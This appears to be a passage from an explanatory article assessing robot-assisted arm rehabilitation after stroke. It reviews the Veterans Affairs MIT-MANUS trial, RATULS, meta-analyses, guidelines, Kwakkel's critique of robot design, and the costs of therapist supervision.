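| Fugl-Meyer, motor part | Impairment | 0–66 | 4 soon after a stroke, 5.25 later |
| Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) | Arm capacity | 0–57 | 6 |
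| Barthel Index | Daily activities | 0–20 | 1.85 |
| Stroke Impact Scale, daily activities | The patient's own rating | 0–100 | 5.9 |

Grasping, gripping and pinching account for 48 of the 57 points on the ARAT, so a patient whose shoulder and elbow improve but whose hand stays clenched will score only slightly higher.

The thresholds apply to one person's change, while trials usually report averages. An average advantage of 2.5 points could mean that every patient gained an extra 2.5, or that one in four gained an extra 10 and the rest gained nothing extra. It helps to know how many patients improved by a worthwhile amount, as well as the average.

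### The Veterans Affairs trial

The neurologist Albert Lo led the first large trial of MIT-MANUS, at four US Veterans Affairs hospitals, and published the results in 2010. The trial had 127 patients, with an average Fugl-Meyer score of 18.9. According to NEJM Clinician, they were an average of 4.7 years past their strokes, long after most spontaneous recovery ends.

The researchers randomly assigned 49 patients to the robot, 50 to intensive training with a therapist and 28 to usual care. The first two groups had 36 one-hour sessions over 12 weeks. The therapists matched the number and intensity of the robot's movements, using a program the team designed specially for the trial.

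At 12 weeks, the robot group was 2.17 Fugl-Meyer points ahead of the usual-care group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 4.58). According to MDedge, the robot group's average rose by slightly more than 1 point and the usual-care group's fell by slightly more than 1, so about half of the difference came from the usual-care group's decline. At 36 weeks, the robot group's lead was 2.88 points and statistically significant. The robot group was also about 8 seconds faster on a test of timed arm tasks.

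Usual care was a weak comparison. The researchers closed that group midway because its patients were not improving, and partly to save money. Accounts differ on what these patients received. A 2010 MIT News article mentions three hours a week of traditional physical therapy, while MDedge reports no structured arm exercise. If MDedge is right, the trial compared 36 hours of robot training with almost no arm training.

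At 12 weeks, the robot group was 0.14 points behind the group treated by therapists, and the confidence interval (−2.94 to 2.65) makes a large difference in either direction unlikely. Krebs, who helped develop MIT-MANUS, told MIT News that a therapist working at the robot's pace could get roughly the same benefit, "but it's not practical". He argued that the robot could make this amount of practice available to more people.

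### RATULS

RATULS was much larger, with 770 patients at four centres in the UK. They were between one week and five years past a first stroke and had moderate or severe difficulty using the arm. Krebs co-authored the trial, so the team is unlikely to have set out to make the robot look bad.

The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three groups. One group trained on MIT-MANUS, and another had enhanced therapy, in which a therapist helped them practise everyday tasks to reach their own goals. Both groups had 45-minute sessions three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. The third had only usual care.

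Rodgers and colleagues mainly measured how many patients improved on the ARAT by a worthwhile amount, which they set at 3 points for the most severely affected patients and up to 6 for the others. At three months, 44% of the robot group had improved by that much, compared with 50% of the enhanced therapy group and 42% of the usual care group. None of the differences was statistically significant.

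The other scales show where each treatment helped:

| Average advantage over usual care at three months | Robot | Enhanced therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Fugl-Meyer, motor part | 2.79 | 2.96 |
| ARAT | 1.37 | 2.54 |
| Barthel Index | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Stroke Impact Scale, daily activities | 0.75 | 5.55 |

The robot reduced impairment about as much as enhanced therapy from therapists did, but only the patients who had enhanced therapy also did significantly better in daily activities. These gains were all below the smallest important change. Enhanced therapy also raised patients' ratings of their mobility by 5.81 points, above the 4.5 points that count as an important change.

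Too little practice probably doesn't explain the robot's result, since patients attended a median of 35 of the 36 sessions and made more than a thousand movement attempts in each. The type of practice is a more likely explanation. The robot programme included no gripping or pinching, which account for 30 of the ARAT's 57 points. Rodgers and colleagues add that many daily tasks need both arms, and that patients may have had too little guidance on using their new movement at home. The therapists had patients practise daily tasks directly.

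The trial had some weaknesses. About 20% of the usual-care group dropped out before the three-month assessment, twice the share in the other groups, and most of those who withdrew were disappointed with the group they were assigned to. Assessors found out which treatment 21% of the robot patients had received, compared with 11–12% of patients in the other groups, though this was more likely to bias the results in the robot's favor than against it. The trial was also designed to detect a difference of 15 percentage points in the success rate, so enhanced therapy's 8-point lead could be real.

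Many patients may also have been too impaired to benefit from any of the treatments. Half of them scored 3 or less on the ARAT at the start, and Rodgers and colleagues think some had little prospect of recovery. The robot might have helped more in a trial of patients with more movement left.

### What the pooled trials show

A single trial can miss a real effect, so reviewers combine results from many. Kwakkel, a rehabilitation researcher in Amsterdam, worked with De Iaco and others on a 2024 review that found 90 randomised trials with 4,311 patients and pooled 86 of the trials. Patients who trained with robots gained 2.23 more Fugl-Meyer points than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.35), or about 3% of the scale.

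The trials used different tests of arm capacity, so the researchers divided each difference by the spread of patients' scores (the standard deviation). The pooled result was 0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18. In RATULS, ARAT scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so 0.04 would be less than one point.

Exoskeletons did better, with a gain in capacity of 0.27. If scores were spread the same way, that would be about 5 points on the ARAT, close to the 6-point change considered important. But this compares separate trials, whose patients may have differed, and the new MIT robot is not an exoskeleton.

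The review also found a gain of 0.28 in basic daily activities, which is puzzling if capacity did not improve. Patients may have become better at managing with the other arm. The result could also be biased, because patients know whether they trained with a robot, and many of the trials were small.

Robotic therapy's measured advantage in reducing impairment has barely changed over time. A 2017 pooled analysis of 38 trials found an advantage of 2.15 points. *The effectiveness of robotic therapy in reducing upper limb spasticity* (2026) pooled 29 trials of patients with spasticity and found an advantage of 1.97 points, but no consistent gain in daily activities. It also found slightly less spasticity at the elbow and wrist, and no significant difference in treatment-related harm.

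The most recent Cochrane review of arm robots appears to be the 2018 edition, which covers 45 trials and 1,619 patients. It seems more favourable because it reports improved "arm function". But Rodgers and colleagues point out that the most common measure under that heading was the Fugl-Meyer scale, which measures impairment. Much of the apparent disagreement between reviews comes from this use of the word "function".

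Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Effects of Robotic-Assisted Upper Extremity Therapy for Stroke Patients*. Across 42 trials with 1,678 patients, they report improvements in motor function, grip strength, daily activities and social participation. For patients in the first months after a stroke and those with severe impairment, they report gains of 8.82 Fugl-Meyer points, well above the threshold for a clinically important change.

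That figure is hard to reconcile with RATULS, where 70% of patients were in the most severe ARAT band and the average advantage was 2.79 points. The trials that Wang and colleagues pooled averaged only 40 patients, and small trials tend to exaggerate benefits because those with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The high figure justifies a large trial early after stroke, but it is not yet strong enough evidence to expect such gains.

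Liu, Zhang and colleagues covered 21 meta-analyses in *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke*, a 2026 umbrella review (a review that combines other reviews). They conclude that robots improve motor function but have no significant advantage in daily activities. Their evidence on daily activities is more mixed than that conclusion, because they label three of the six results as significant, although one of those three has a confidence interval that includes zero.

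The umbrella review's totals of 535 trials and 27,598 patients are also misleading, because they count many trials more than once. After removing duplicates, Liu and colleagues had 310 separate studies. De Iaco and Kwakkel's review is one of the 21 reviews covered, so the umbrella review does not independently confirm its findings.

Reviewers disagree about whether the benefit lasts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Short and long-term effects of robot-assisted therapy on upper limb motor function*, found gains at the end of treatment that had disappeared by follow-up. In RATULS, however, the robot group was still 2.54 Fugl-Meyer points ahead after six months, and in the Veterans Affairs trial the robot group was still ahead at 36 weeks. The small reduction in impairment can evidently last, at least after 12 weeks of training.

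Researchers also disagree about which patients benefit most. Wang and colleagues say severely impaired patients do, while Kwakkel found larger gains in capacity in trials whose patients started with better Fugl-Meyer scores. Liu and colleagues compare two meta-analyses, one that found a significant benefit only in severe cases and another that found one only in mild to moderate cases. A clinic couldn't use these results to decide which patients should get robot therapy.

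### What guidelines emphasise

The American Heart Association was once fairly positive about arm robots. In its 2010 guidance, quoted by Krebs and Hogan, it wrote that robots offer the practice patients need "with less therapist assistance". On 27 August 2026, three weeks after MIT's announcement, the association published a *2026 Guideline for Adult Stroke Rehabilitation and Recovery*. The new guideline replaces a 2016 version and draws on research up to late 2025 (Meglio, 2026, *AHA/ASA Issue New Guideline for Adult Stroke Rehabilitation and Recovery*).

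The American Stroke Association's *Sensorimotor Impairments and Activities*, a summary for health professionals, emphasises individualised, intensive practice of specific tasks and lists supportive technologies among the useful strategies. A robot could fit this approach if it helped a patient practise drinking from a cup, but would fit less easily if it only moved the arm between targets on a screen.

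In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reviewed arm robots for its guideline *Stroke rehabilitation in adults* (2023). Its reasons for the review included uncertainty about how far robots help an arm recover, whether they might harm it, and whether patients can use them without a health professional. The evidence on quality of life was especially limited. Two trials with 215 patients showed an average difference of 0.73 points on a 100-point scale, and NICE rated the certainty of that result as very low.

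### Kwakkel's case for going back to theory

Kwakkel concludes that manufacturers should stop flooding health services with new arm robots and rethink their designs from the start. He writes that more than 38 types have reached the market in two decades without a larger average effect. In his view, designers have skipped the question of how a patient learns to use a damaged arm.

He argues that most recovery of normal movement happens in the first five to eight weeks after a stroke, largely through spontaneous repair. Later improvement comes mainly from *compensation*, in which the patient finds a different way to do the task, such as leaning forward to reach a cup. A robot that helps only with the original movement may do little for this later learning.

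People learn a skill by solving the same problem under varying conditions, such as different speeds and distances. Repeating one movement many times gives them less to solve. Kwakkel therefore thinks patients should explore movements themselves, get help only when they need it, and have more control than the robot.

He compares this with drug development, where researchers normally have some account of how a drug acts before doctors prescribe it. He argues that robot designers should likewise explain how their device is meant to affect learning, then check whether patients regain their old movements or compensate. The Fugl-Meyer scale can't show this clearly because stronger muscles also raise the score.

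A weakness in this argument is that therapists don't have a complete theory either. Kwakkel (2025), in *Roboter für die oberen Gliedmaßen nach einem Schlaganfall*, calls the evidence for early, intensive practice with therapists impressive, but says that how patients learn from it is still largely unexplained. A treatment can work before anyone knows why, but when many devices have produced the same small result, developing a theory of what they lack is more promising than building more of them.

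Kwakkel does not reject robots altogether. He mentions a suggestion that AI could improve how patient and device interact in real time, which is close to the MIT team's goal. The team would still need to explain why imitating the forces a therapist applies should help a patient learn.

### Would a freer, more personal robot do better?

Supporters of new robots can reply that the old ones were too limited. Many could move the arm in only a few directions, and none responded to a particular patient the way a skilled therapist does. On this view, the trials provide little evidence about a robot that moves freely and learns from therapists.

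De Iaco and Kwakkel's review partly tests whether restricted movement is the main problem. If it were, robots that control more directions of movement should have produced better results, but the reviewers found no such link for impairment, strength or capacity. They also found no link between results and support against gravity, virtual games, total treatment time or year of publication.

The test is weak because it compares whole trials that differ in many other ways. A robot that can move in six directions may still assist poorly in all of them. The reply also gets some support from the better results with exoskeletons, which guide the arm's joints and not only the hand. Still, anyone who expects freer movement to transform recovery has to explain why no trend appears across dozens of trials.

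RATULS counts more directly against the reply. The trial used three connected modules, for the shoulder and elbow, the wrist, and the hand, so it went well beyond reaching in a plane. The robot was also already personalised, giving more or less help according to the patient's ability. It followed fixed rules, though, and a model trained on a therapist might respond better to fatigue or a sudden spasm.

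Enhanced therapy in RATULS also gives a rough idea of what a perfect copy of a therapist could achieve. Those patients worked with real therapists, who could feel the arm, talk to the patient and change the exercise, but their average advantage over usual care was 2.96 Fugl-Meyer points and 2.54 ARAT points. A robot that reproduced only what the therapists did with their hands would probably not do better in the same number of hours.

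Robot therapy could do better if it gave patients many more hours of training than a therapist can. The number of repetitions matters here, but few trials reported it. Patients in the robot group averaged 806 repetitions a session in the 23 trials that gave a figure, while patients in the comparison group averaged 358 in the seven that gave one. These were not all the same trials. Researchers who count a comparison group's movements may also be the ones who make its training unusually intensive, so the usual gap could be wider.

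If robots typically give patients at least twice as many repetitions, the lack of a gain in capacity suggests that repetition alone is not enough. De Iaco and Kwakkel also found no link between the number of repetitions and the size of the effect. Zhang and colleagues, however, found significant gains only in trials with more than 15 hours of training. Both results could be right if patients need a minimum amount of practice, beyond which the content matters more. Patients in the RATULS robot group received a median of more than 23 hours, so the 15-hour threshold does not explain that trial's result.

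The MIT team may do better to target hand function than to add repetitions. Kwakkel cites evidence that about 60% of improvement in arm capacity depends on recovery of the hand, and less on moving the hand into place. None of the exercises in the MIT training sessions required the volunteer to pick anything up.

### Can robots save therapists' time?

If a robot matched the results of ordinary therapy with less of a therapist's time, a clinic could treat more patients. Given the shortage of therapists, this is the strongest practical argument for the MIT system.

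In RATULS, patients who trained with robots and those given enhanced therapy had nearly equal impairment. The robot group scored 0.17 Fugl-Meyer points lower, with a confidence interval from −2.18 to 1.95, so a difference of 4 points is very unlikely. The robot group probably did worse in daily activities. Its patients rated themselves 4.81 points lower on the Stroke Impact Scale, and the confidence interval (−9.48 to −0.12) includes differences large enough to matter.

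The right comparison also depends on what patients would get without the robot. Robot training should be compared with enhanced therapy if they would otherwise see a therapist, and with usual care if they would otherwise get no extra training. RATULS showed a small reduction in impairment compared with usual care but no clear benefit in using the arm, and extending the treatment to more people is worth little if it doesn't help them do more.

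How much staff time a robot saves depends on how the clinic organises the sessions. In the Veterans Affairs trial, an hour with the robot took 15 minutes of a therapist's time, according to *Welcoming the robot therapist* (2010), a blog post by the consultancy Health Business Group. In RATULS, a therapist or assistant stayed with each patient throughout the robot sessions, so the robot saved no staff time.

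MIT News reported in 2010 that robot therapy in the Veterans Affairs trial cost $9,977 per patient, 21% more than intensive therapy, which cost $8,269. *An economic analysis of robot-assisted therapy for long-term upper-limb impairment after stroke* (Wagner, Lo and colleagues, 2011) put robot therapy at $5,152, 30% less than intensive therapy at $7,382. The later analysis assumed that two patients used the equipment at once, which probably accounts for much of the change.

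Wagner and colleagues also included the cost of the patients' other healthcare over 36 weeks. Total costs were $17,831 with the robot, $19,746 with intensive therapy and $19,098 with usual care, which they describe as comparable. They were uncertain whether the robot was cost-effective, because changes in quality of life were modest and did not differ significantly.

In RATULS, total costs over six months were £5,387 per patient with the robot, £4,451 with enhanced therapy and £3,785 with usual care. The National Health Service usually pays no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in full health. *Economic evaluation of robot-assisted training versus an enhanced upper limb therapy programme* (Fernandez-Garcia, Ternent and colleagues, 2021) found essentially no chance that the robot was cost-effective at that limit. Enhanced therapy also exceeded it, at £74,100 for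 each such year.

Their figures also allow an estimate of what shared supervision would save. The training itself cost £2,872 per patient with the robot and £1,399 with enhanced therapy. Since they assumed the same staff time for both, the difference of £1,473 is roughly the cost of the equipment. If one therapist supervised several robot patients at once, the cost would fall as follows:

| Patients per therapist | Staff | Equipment | Total per patient |
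|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,399 | £1,473 | £2,872 |
| 2 | £700 | £1,473 | £2,173 |
| 3 | £466 | £1,473 | £1,939 |
| 4 | £350 | £1,473 | £1,823 |

Even with four patients per therapist, the robot would cost more than the £1,399 for individual enhanced therapy. With three patients per therapist, the robot would be cheaper only if the equipment cost less than £933 per patient. A clinic could get below that figure by buying a cheaper robot, treating more patients with it or using it for longer. In the analysis by Fernandez-Garcia and colleagues, extending the robot's life from five years to seven saved about £300 per patient.

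Italian figures show how much the cost of therapy depends on the price of the robot. *Costs and cost effectiveness of the use of telerehabilitation training* summarises an analysis of the NeReBot robot. Its hourly cost fell from €25 with one patient per therapist to €11 with four. If only the staff cost changed, the robot accounted for about €6 an hour. In RATULS, the robot accounted for about £41 a session.

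At a hospital in Rome, one therapist already routinely oversees three patients on robots and similar devices, according to *Cost analysis of technological vs. conventional upper limb rehabilitation*. In an earlier feasibility study there, one therapist oversaw up to four patients without reducing the amount or quality of therapy. *Technology-assisted stroke rehabilitation in Mexico* reports that therapy in a gym of robots and other devices produced results at least as good as those of traditional therapy, but the study was a small pilot without long-term follow-up.

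Better adaptation could help most by reducing the therapist's workload. *Automated patient-robot assignment for a robotic rehabilitation gym* explains that robots which adjust the difficulty themselves spare the therapist from constantly changing the settings. A system like MIT's might therefore be worth having even if patients recovered no better with it, as long as it let one therapist safely supervise more patients. The team could test this by counting how often a therapist has to step in, long before a trial could show any effect on recovery.

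Price remains an obstacle. In 2010, Krebs expected mass production to make robots cheap enough for people's homes within ten years. Liu and colleagues still give a price range of $9,000 to $100,000. Kwakkel puts robots like MIT-MANUS at about €50,000 to €60,000 and complex exoskeletons at €150,000 or more, before maintenance, software and staff training. The MIT team has not published a price for its system. The robot in its published experiments has one industrial arm, so a two-arm version would add the price of another.

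Home use could save the most staff time, but there is little evidence on it. In one study, 12 people trained with a robot at home for 30 days after two supervised sessions in a clinic. They could take part only if they had a carer, so their families may have taken on some supervision. A robot strong enough to lift a limp arm would also need safeguards against the spasms and sensor faults that a therapist might otherwise catch.
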